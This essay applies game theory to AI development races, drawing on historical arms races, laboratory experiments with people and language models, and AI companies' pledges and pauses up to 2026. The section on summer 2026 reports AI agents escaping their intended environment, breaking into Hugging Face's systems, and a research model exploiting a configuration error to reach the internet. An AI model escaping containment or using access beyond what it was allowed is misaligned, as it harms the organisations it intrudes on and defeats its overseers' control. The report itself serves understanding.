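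Harsanyi's method normally treats *t* as common knowledge, which is another strong assumption. Suppose 10% of companies are unworried, and every worried company knows this. Each worried company also thinks that 60% of the other worried companies wrongly put the share at 70% and will therefore race. It therefore puts its chance of meeting a rival that pauses at 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. That is below 44%, so it races. Most companies are worried about catastrophe and know that most others are too, but they race because they misjudge what the others believe.

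A rival's capability may be as uncertain as its attitude to risk. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite it among research on how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation. A policy of openness has to specify what rivals should reveal, because learning that a rival is worried makes pausing more attractive in the matrix, while learning that it is close behind can make a leader cut precautions, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When rivals can respond over time, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

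### Doubts about a rival's rationality

*Racing to Ruin* shows how much a forecast can change when players are unsure of each other's rationality. In the earlier example, the annual risk is a constant 50% and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Under those conditions, firms less than 64% sure of each other's rationality always race until disaster.

If both firms are rational and this is common knowledge, however, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if the news takes an average of 30 months or more to arrive. If the average delay is two years, the race ends in every equilibrium. The firms' belief that a rival might be a fanatic who never stops is therefore enough to change the forecast, even if neither firm is one.

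Firms need less trust in each other if they learn immediately when a rival stops, but they still need some. In units of current annual profits, racing until disaster is worth 1.67 to each firm. A firm that stops first gets 3.33 if its rival is rational and immediately stops too, but only 1 if its rival is a fanatic. It will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to be rational. If both firms are rational but each puts that probability below 29%, they race until disaster.

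If news takes more than 30 months on average to arrive, a firm won't stop first even if it is certain that its rival is rational. By the time the rival responds, the firm has lost too much profit and faced too much risk. The two firms might still stop together on a date they both expect, because then neither has to wait for the other's response.

Even when news reaches each firm after a fairly short delay and both firms are known to be rational, each would prefer to stop second and keep the small lead it gains in the meantime. The race can therefore continue past the point where both want it to end. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay once the delay is short enough, because the advantage from stopping second becomes too small to justify the extra risk.

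These results assume that a firm can't restart once it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their argument that perfectly informed rational firms must stop fails without this assumption. They add that the threat to resume could also make an earlier stop possible. AI developers can resume training after a pause, so they learn less from seeing a rival stop than firms in the model do.

### Allied fears of a German atomic bomb

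Historical races show what can happen when these beliefs are wrong. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, believed they were racing Hitler and might be behind.

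Germany had a uranium project, but early in 1942 its army concluded that the work would not affect the war and gave up control of it. Germany never mounted an industrial effort to build a bomb, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, the Allies learned how little progress Germany had made when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

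An equilibrium forecast based on the Allies' beliefs would have been that both sides would race. If the Allies came second, Germany might have had a monopoly on the bomb, so racing was their best response to a Germany that was racing. The forecast would have been right about the United States but wrong about Germany, which was not racing.

If the Allies had known the truth about Germany's programme in 1942, the forecast would have depended on whether the bomb was worth its cost without a German rival. The best evidence comes from what happened after the Strasbourg discovery. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but almost everybody else carried on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan nine months after the discovery. This suggests that the American government preferred to build the bomb whether or not Germany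 was building one, as if racing were its dominant strategy. It doesn't prove this, because the Allies had already built the main factories by late 1944, so finishing the bomb cost much less than building one from scratch.

The Germans also held false beliefs. In August 1945, the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. Several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they had assumed they were ahead. A forecast based on their beliefs would have predicted that neither side would complete a bomb during the war.

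Each side was therefore badly wrong about the other, but the outcome may still have been an equilibrium. If Germany lacked the resources to finish a bomb in time, it would have gained nothing by racing, even with full knowledge of the Manhattan Project. The United States would also have gained nothing by stopping if it wanted the bomb whether or not Germany was building one. An analyst who saw only the outcome could easily mistake it for evidence that the two sides understood each other.

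### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the United States was falling dangerously behind. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

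Satellite photographs undermined the claim. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four, and America had more.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In the race matrix, a company that intends to race has a reason to promise that it will pause. Khrushchev instead had a reason to exaggerate his missile force, because he hoped this would deter the United States. The bluff also gave American politicians an argument for building more missiles.

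In 1958, Americans believed the Soviet Union was racing, meaning that it was deploying missiles as fast as possible. Given that belief, an equilibrium forecast would have been for the United States to race too, whether the game was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. With accurate information, the United States would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it could hold back once it was confident that the Soviet Union was holding back too.

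The United States kept building after it learned the truth, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That fits a prisoner's dilemma better, but domestic politics could also explain it, since Kennedy had promised a build-up and the Air Force wanted a much larger force.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of this period, gave a different explanation in September 1967. He said in a speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about the forces the Soviet Union was planning. His explanation is closer to a stag hunt in which one side can't tell whether the other intends to hold back. He may have been justifying the purchase of too many missiles, but his distinction between existing and planned forces is sound. Satellites could count Soviet launchers in 1961, but they couldn't show how many the Soviet Union would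 decide to build next.

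## How well equilibrium predicts behaviour in experiments and conflicts

Nobody knows exactly how Kennedy or Khrushchev valued the possible outcomes of the missile race, so an analyst whose forecast fails can always say the assumed payoffs were wrong. Experimenters have less of this problem because they choose the payoffs, explain the rules and pay players in cash. Players may still care about things other than money, but a large gap between their choices and the equilibrium is harder to explain away.

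### An AI race in the laboratory

The closest test of a forecast about AI developers is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that are level get 50 each. In each round, a player also earns 1 if both play Safe, 2 if both play Unsafe, 2.4 for playing Unsafe alone and 0.6 for playing Safe alone.

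A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. If it played Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group. If it played Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance is half as large. A company that finishes behind keeps its round earnings, whatever risks it took.

Fernández Domingos and Han look for equilibria among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival has a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for each of two safe players who tie. Opening with Safe and then copying is harder to exploit, and is the only equilibrium at this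 level of risk.

The table shows what players would do in equilibrium and how often the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han report both sets of results, but they compare people's choices with an evolutionary model, not directly with the equilibrium.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium play | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All Unsafe | 64% |
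| 60% | All Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | All Safe | 56% |

The equilibrium correctly predicts 64% of individual choices at the lowest risk and 44% at the highest. Across all 338 people it is right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its worst prediction is that raising the risk from 60% to 90% would switch all the players from Unsafe to Safe, when the increase actually made no difference.

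Part of that failure comes from which strategies the analysis allows. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a player's rival opens with Safe and then copies the player's moves. If the player chooses Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth onwards, it stays half a step ahead until the end. Even with the chance of a setback, its expected payoff is about 64, more than the 59 it would get by staying safe. The rival can't prevent this because it can never make up the half step. So if players can use any strategy, all-Safe play is not an equilibrium even at 90%. If they can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, all-Safe and all-Unsafe play are both equilibria at 60% and at 90%. An analyst can therefore get three different forecasts from the same rules by allowing different strategies.

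### What moved the players

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected risk-seeking people to play Unsafe more often. They measured risk preference by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The data supported neither hypothesis.

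The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. People in it played Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others. But they joined later and came from a different mix of backgrounds, and 67 of the 97 were from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The effect of the risk level is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

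Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

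The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result barely reaches significance, and only if the analysis includes the player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns are only associations, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

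Their evolutionary model comes close to the results only when it includes a lot of noise. At the best-fitting setting, a player comparing strategies copies an equally successful one 50% of the time, and one that earns 50 more, half the value of the prize, only 62% of the time. The model therefore fits the choices by letting players nearly ignore the payoffs that equilibrium analysis relies on.

The design also limits what we can learn about AI from the experiment. The bonus was at most £5, the session took about 20 minutes, and each person ran one race, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. More importantly, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. Joining the race therefore exposes a player to a new danger, whereas in the matrix with *p*, *W* and *D* it adds none. People's choices in the experiment are weak evidence of how they would act if one company's accident could ruin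 everyone.

### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to AI language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Such runs are cheap, so researchers could use models to test thousands of variations if the models behaved like people. The team first checked whether a model could follow the game.

They audited Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, with 685 answers to questions about the race.

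| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model gave a valid move in every round, but a player who can't calculate an expected payoff can choose a best response only by luck. The model's moves also changed with the presentation. It played Unsafe 52% of the time with the standard instructions and 61% when a card spelled out the immediate consequences of each move, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story of the race. The story affected the model's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did. The model failed the comprehension questions for this version, so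 its choices there are not evidence of strategy.

The audit covers only this small model, and newer ones may follow the game much better. Pham and colleagues also ran races with seven newer models, whose choices varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average but reaches it differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is much closer to the equilibrium of the four-strategy game than anything people did, so the model is a poor substitute for human players.

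Instructions also affect models far more than temperament affects people. Telling a model that its executive loved risk, rather than hated it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's taste for risk, as measured by the gambles, was almost unrelated to how they played. A researcher could therefore produce nearly any result by choosing the model and the description of its role. Pham and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the models, prompts and settings they tested, and that model outputs cannot replace human participants.

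### Laboratory patent races

Experiments on patent races test a prediction about effort rather than risk. In the model from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. David Zizzo tested this experimentally in a 2002 paper with the same main title.

Players who were level did invest more near the end of the race. But Zizzo found that people generally invested more as they progressed, which the theory doesn't explain. Leaders invested no more than followers unless the follower was a long way behind. The race also didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened, although the theory predicts that a follower that far behind will give up. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

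*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports results closer to the theory. Players tried hardest when they were level, less hard when they were ahead and least when they were behind. This race had no fixed last round, and players could benefit from knowledge that spilled over from their rival, so the two experiments tested slightly different games. Together they support the forecast that close races are intense more strongly than they support any forecast about which side will try harder.

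### Games that people play once

Players in race experiments make many decisions and might fail at any of them, so simpler games show more clearly where equilibrium predictions go wrong. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested pairs of games that people played only once. In one version of each game, behaviour matched the equilibrium well. When they changed the payoffs, behaviour departed from the theoretical prediction, whether theory predicted a small change or a large one.

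In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number in cents, and the player who named the higher number also pays an amount *R* to the other. Each player does best by naming one less than the other, so nobody should choose 300. If nobody chooses 300, nobody should choose 299 either, and so on down to 180, which is the only equilibrium whatever the size of *R*.

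Goeree and Holt had 50 students play the game with *R* at 180 and at 5. When *R* was 180, nearly 80% of them chose the equilibrium claim, and the average claim was 201. When *R* was 5, about the same share chose the highest possible claim, and the average was 280. When the penalty *R* is small, a player who claims too much loses very little, and a high claim pays well if the other player also makes one.

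A second game, like the inspection game between a firm and its rival, has no stable pair of fixed choices. The row player picks Top or Bottom and the column player picks Left or Right. The row player earns 80 cents for Top and Left or for Bottom and Right, and 40 cents otherwise. The column player earns 40 cents when the row player earns 80, and 80 cents when the row player earns 40. Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff for Top and Left.

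| Row player's prize for Top and Left | Top, in equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, the row player's own prize does not affect how often that player chooses Top. Real row players went for the large prize and avoided the small one. Column players seem to have expected this and played fairly close to their equilibrium frequencies.

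In the equilibrium of the inspection game, a firm that faces a heavier penalty cheats just as often. The row players' behaviour suggests that a real firm would cheat less, at least at first. A regulator who trusted the equilibrium would wrongly conclude that higher fines can't reduce cheating.

Goeree and Holt chose their payoffs to show equilibrium at its best and worst, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it fails. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by having a computer generate 2,416 two-player games with two choices per player. They recruited 4,900 people online, gave each person 20 of the games, and collected 93,460 decisions. Nobody learned the result of one game before playing the next.

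Nash equilibrium scored 24% on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the players' decisions gets 100%. An analyst who knows the equilibrium therefore gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to the network's accuracy, which is not the same as being right in 24% of the games. A model that combined level-1 reasoning, quantal response and a dislike of risk scored 82%.

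The score rose to 97% when Zhu and colleagues let the players' errors and depth of reasoning vary from game to game. People made more errors in complicated games, such as those that require several steps of reasoning about the other player or have very unequal payoffs. A forecast of a race should therefore be more reliable in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the dominant strategy, than in a game where players need several steps of reasoning about each other to see that racing is the best choice.

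These are all first attempts by people without feedback, so they test Nash's idealised argument for equilibrium and not his mass-action argument.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In 1950, Dresher and Flood first tested a prisoner's dilemma by having the same two people play it 100 times. According to Goeree and Holt, the players cooperated fairly often, although each would have earned more in any single round by defecting, the equivalent of racing. Nash objected that this was one long game with many moves, because the players could respond to each other. He was right, but the forecast still fails, because if both players know that the game ends after 100 rounds, the equilibrium of the long game is also to defect every time.

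When nobody knows which round is the last, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium. In a 2018 survey of experiments on such games, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate more when theory allows lasting cooperation, but that many groups fail to cooperate even then. A better predictor is whether cooperation is still worthwhile for a player unsure what the other will do, an idea close to risk dominance.

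In one of their own experiments, from 2011, players got 25 points each if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 each if both cooperated. A player who defected alone got 50 and left the other with 12. The chance of another round was either 50% or 75%. With 40 points for mutual cooperation and a 50% chance of another round, a grim trigger can support cooperation but isn't risk-dominant, and cooperation stayed uncommon as players gained experience. With the same payoffs and a 75% chance, the grim trigger is risk-dominant, and cooperation became common. The grim trigger is also risk-dominant with 48 points and a 50% chance, but results there were mixed.

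The same calculation gives a stricter condition for companies A and B to pause. A grim trigger can support their pause if the contest has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to use the grim trigger or to race every year should pause only if that chance is at least 60%. If the companies behave as people did in these experiments, their pause would probably break down if the chance is between 50% and 60%, and might break down if it is just above 60%.

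Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that most players use a few simple strategies, such as always defecting, copying the other player's last move, or grim trigger (cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting). Fernández Domingos and Han think their own players' responses to a rival's last move fit this pattern. They also note that measured attitudes to risk predict little about cooperation, both in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and in their race.

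### Where equilibrium predicts well

Professional footballers come very close to equilibrium when they take penalties. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. In a 2003 study, the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta used 1,417 penalties from professional matches to calculate how often the kicker scored with each combination of choices. In this table, "natural side" means the side to which the kicker finds it easier to shoot.

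| | Goalkeeper goes to natural side | Goalkeeper goes to other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to natural side** | 70% | 93% |
| **Kicker shoots to other side** | 95% | 58% |

In a penalty kick, the kicker and goalkeeper each do worse if they are predictable, so in equilibrium both choose sides at random. The equilibrium prediction is that kickers shoot to their weaker side 38.5% of the time and goalkeepers dive to that side 42.0% of the time. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%. In a 2001 study of tennis, Mark Walker and John Wooders similarly found that top players won about equally often with serves to either side, as equilibrium predicts, though they switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

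Experience can also bring ordinary people close to equilibrium if mistakes cost enough. Goeree and Holt describe an earlier experiment in which students played the traveller's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners. Each student could claim from 80 to 200, and the equilibrium claim was 80.

| Penalty for the higher claim | Average claim in the last three rounds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 195 |
| 10 | 186 |
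| 20 | 119 |
| 25 | 138 |
| 50 | 85 |
| 80 | 81 |

Players ended up almost exactly at the equilibrium when the penalty was 50 or 80, but not when it was 5. In that case, claims rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, so players moved further from the equilibrium as they gained experience.

In penalty kicks and the high-penalty dilemma, players face the same simple decision many times, see the result at once and lose a lot by choosing badly. Each game also has only one equilibrium, so nobody has to guess which one the others expect. In professional sport, players who are easy to exploit also tend to lose their jobs.

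A decisive race to build superintelligence would share only one of these features, the serious consequences of mistakes. Developers would face it once, might learn the result too late to act on it, and could be in a stag hunt with two equilibria. Routine contests between AI companies, over prices or the timing of a new model, share more of these features, so equilibrium forecasts deserve more trust there.

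It is also unclear whether skill in one game carries over to another. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game with the same structure as a penalty. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley then tested professional poker, bridge and football players in similar games and reported in 2010 that the professionals did no better than students. If the second result is more typical, years of commercial competition may not teach a chief executive to play a decisive race as theory predicts.

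### Forecasting real conflicts

Players in laboratory games know the rules, but someone forecasting a real conflict has to work out what the sides want and can do, as well as what they will choose. In a study published in 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested how well game theorists do this. He wrote short descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists who occupied a museum. He disguised the parties' identities and listed several possible outcomes for each conflict.

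Green gave the descriptions to three groups. Twenty-one game theorists predicted the outcomes, and so did a second group, mostly students, using their unaided judgement. A third group acted out the conflicts in the roles of the people involved, and Green took the decision they reached as the forecast.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
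| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

Green added two more conflicts in 2005. Role-play forecasts were right about 60% of the time across all eight conflicts, and the game theorists' advantage in accuracy over unaided judgement nearly disappeared.

The strongest objection to these studies is that they tested game theorists' forecasts, which may not reflect what game theory predicts. An expert who reads a page about a nurses' strike has to guess the payoffs, and may then rely on intuition instead of solving a game. The game theorists also differed from the students in both method and education, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The sample was only eight conflicts, which Green chose himself, and a different set might have changed the ranking. Role-play also had the advantage of using several people for each forecast and letting them respond to one another.

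These objections weaken the case against equilibrium more than they weaken the case for role-play. Anyone forecasting an AI race also has to guess the payoffs from incomplete descriptions, so the game theorists' difficulties are relevant even if the theory is sound. But the role-players were acting out familiar kinds of dispute. Students pretending to run an AI company may have much less idea of what its directors would do if they thought they were a few months from superintelligence.

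### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims far better results for a computer model he began developing around 1980. (He is not the Ethan Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) He and his supporters often say its forecasts are about 90% accurate. The figure comes largely from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which used a version called Policon in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, who worked on the project, described the results in 1995.

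The model uses estimates from experts on the issue and doesn't calculate the Nash equilibrium of a payoff table. The experts first list everyone who will try to influence a decision, such as a government's decision about how long an AI pause should last. They then estimate what each party wants, how much power it has and how much it cares.

| Party | Preferred pause | Power | Concern | Power × concern |
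|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry group | 0 months | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Finance ministry | 6 months | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Safety regulator | 24 months | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |

The starting forecast is the weighted median, here 6 months, which is the position with no more than half the total weight on either side. The model then simulates rounds in which each party estimates whether it would gain by pressing another to change its position. Some parties give way and others compromise, which changes the forecast, and the rounds end when further pressure no longer seems worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita's later versions use more game theory, including uncertainty about whether a rival is tough or weak, but they still start from the experts' estimates.

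Critics doubt that the model is responsible for the accuracy, because people who know what every party wants and how powerful it is may already be able to guess the result. Feder's own account supports this doubt, since he reported that the CIA's ordinary analysts were also right about 90% of the time. He thought the model's advantage was precision, and said it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often as the analysts did. Many of the other forecasts were for private clients, so outsiders can't check whether the published successes are typical.

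A fairer test compares the model with a simple rule that uses the same information. *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book, made this comparison for EU decisions. An average of the parties' positions, weighted by power and concern, predicted the outcomes at least as well as a bargaining model derived from Bueno de Mesquita's. In the example of the pause, that average is about 9 months, which can be calculated by hand from the table.

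## Whether AI developers have behaved as the racing equilibrium predicts

AI companies have made public promises and decisions about how fast to move since 2018, so an analyst can compare a race forecast with what they did. But almost anything a growing company does can look like racing in hindsight, so the table sets out what each of three explanations predicts.

| | If racing is dominant | If racing and pausing are both equilibria | If developers aren't playing an equilibrium |
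|---|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral pauses** | Companies pause alone only if it costs little speed or saves them a private loss | Pauses are rare, and end soon unless rivals follow | Companies pause after accidents or internal disputes, even at a high cost |
| **Conditional pledges** | Companies make them freely and break them once rivals pause | Companies keep them once they can see rivals pausing | Companies keep or break them whatever rivals do |
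| **Matched pledges** | Companies match words, or promises that don't affect speed | Several companies slow down together | Companies copy a rival whether or not it pays |
| **Broken promises** | Companies break promises to slow down once these become costly | Companies break them when they stop trusting rivals | Companies let promises lapse even when keeping them would pay |

A company that keeps racing is not always evidence against Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which only the leader holds back and a firm that is behind always races.

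The last column fits almost any behaviour. To test it, an analyst has to replace it with a definite rule, such as "a company slows down after its own accidents and ignores everyone else's".

### Promises made before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, which could end a race. The company suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

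There is no public sign that OpenAI has acted on its promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. This is what we would expect if racing is the dominant strategy, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies and would have reason to decide that none does. It is equally consistent with OpenAI having made the promise sincerely and believing that no rival has qualified. Even if OpenAI did help a rival, that would not clearly count against the racing prediction, since a company with no hope of catching up would lose little by helping the leader.

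In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. But Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may have done part of what the letter asked without changing its plans.

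Developers may have had a reason not to pause besides the obvious one, fear of rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei says he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. If other developers agreed, they were closer to a deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, because even a pause that everyone joined would have gained them little. But Amodei wrote this three years later, and a company that had kept going only because it feared its rivals could offer the same explanation.

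Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, originally included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy is close to a best response written down in advance. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would abandon an unconditional promise as keeping it became a disadvantage. A company in a stag hunt would have the same reason to drop the promise, because it also does worst by pausing alone. Anthropic's condition, that it have a lead, fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues better than either simple game, because a leader in that model can give up some of its lead for safety.

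### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

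Anthropic reported incidents of its own that summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

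In the matrix with *p*, *W* and *D*, even a company worried about the risk does better to race if its rival is racing, so a higher estimate of the risk can't explain a unilateral pause.

Private losses can explain why a company would pause after its own accident. At *W* = 10, a safe win is worth 20 more than a rival's safe win, so at a 5% risk each percentage point of the chance of winning is worth 0.19. If an 11-day pause reduced OpenAI's chance by two percentage points, the company would lose 0.38. It would still pause if doing so prevented more than 0.38 in losses from lawsuits, departing customers or stolen models. A short pause of this kind is therefore consistent with racing being the dominant strategy in the larger contest.

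OpenAI had reason to fear such losses. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may also have felt able to pause for a few weeks because its new model had made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, and a company that thinks it is ahead loses less by stopping.

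There is also evidence of real concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If OpenAI's other leaders agreed, the September pause might be a small example of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which the developer in front pauses until safety catches up.

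A third possible explanation is that OpenAI would have paused even if it had no competitors. Both of its pauses followed its own accidents, and the second ended after it had made repairs. A factory that stops a production line after an injury behaves in much the same way.

### The September pledges

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

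Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. This describes a stag hunt as well as it does a prisoner's dilemma. The letter is better evidence against a deadlock, since people who preferred a race would have little reason to ask for the means to slow it. But the signatures did not commit any company to anything.

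On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk endorsed the call to pace development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

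The companies matched a pledge about inspection and put off any commitment on speed, as an analyst would expect if racing is the dominant strategy. However, inspection would also come first in a stag hunt, because companies need to be able to check on each other before they can safely slow down. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Holding back products while research continues could make restraint harder, because it hides a company's progress from its rivals.

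A company may also make a safety pledge to win, because good practices can attract researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also pushes rivals to race to superintelligence.

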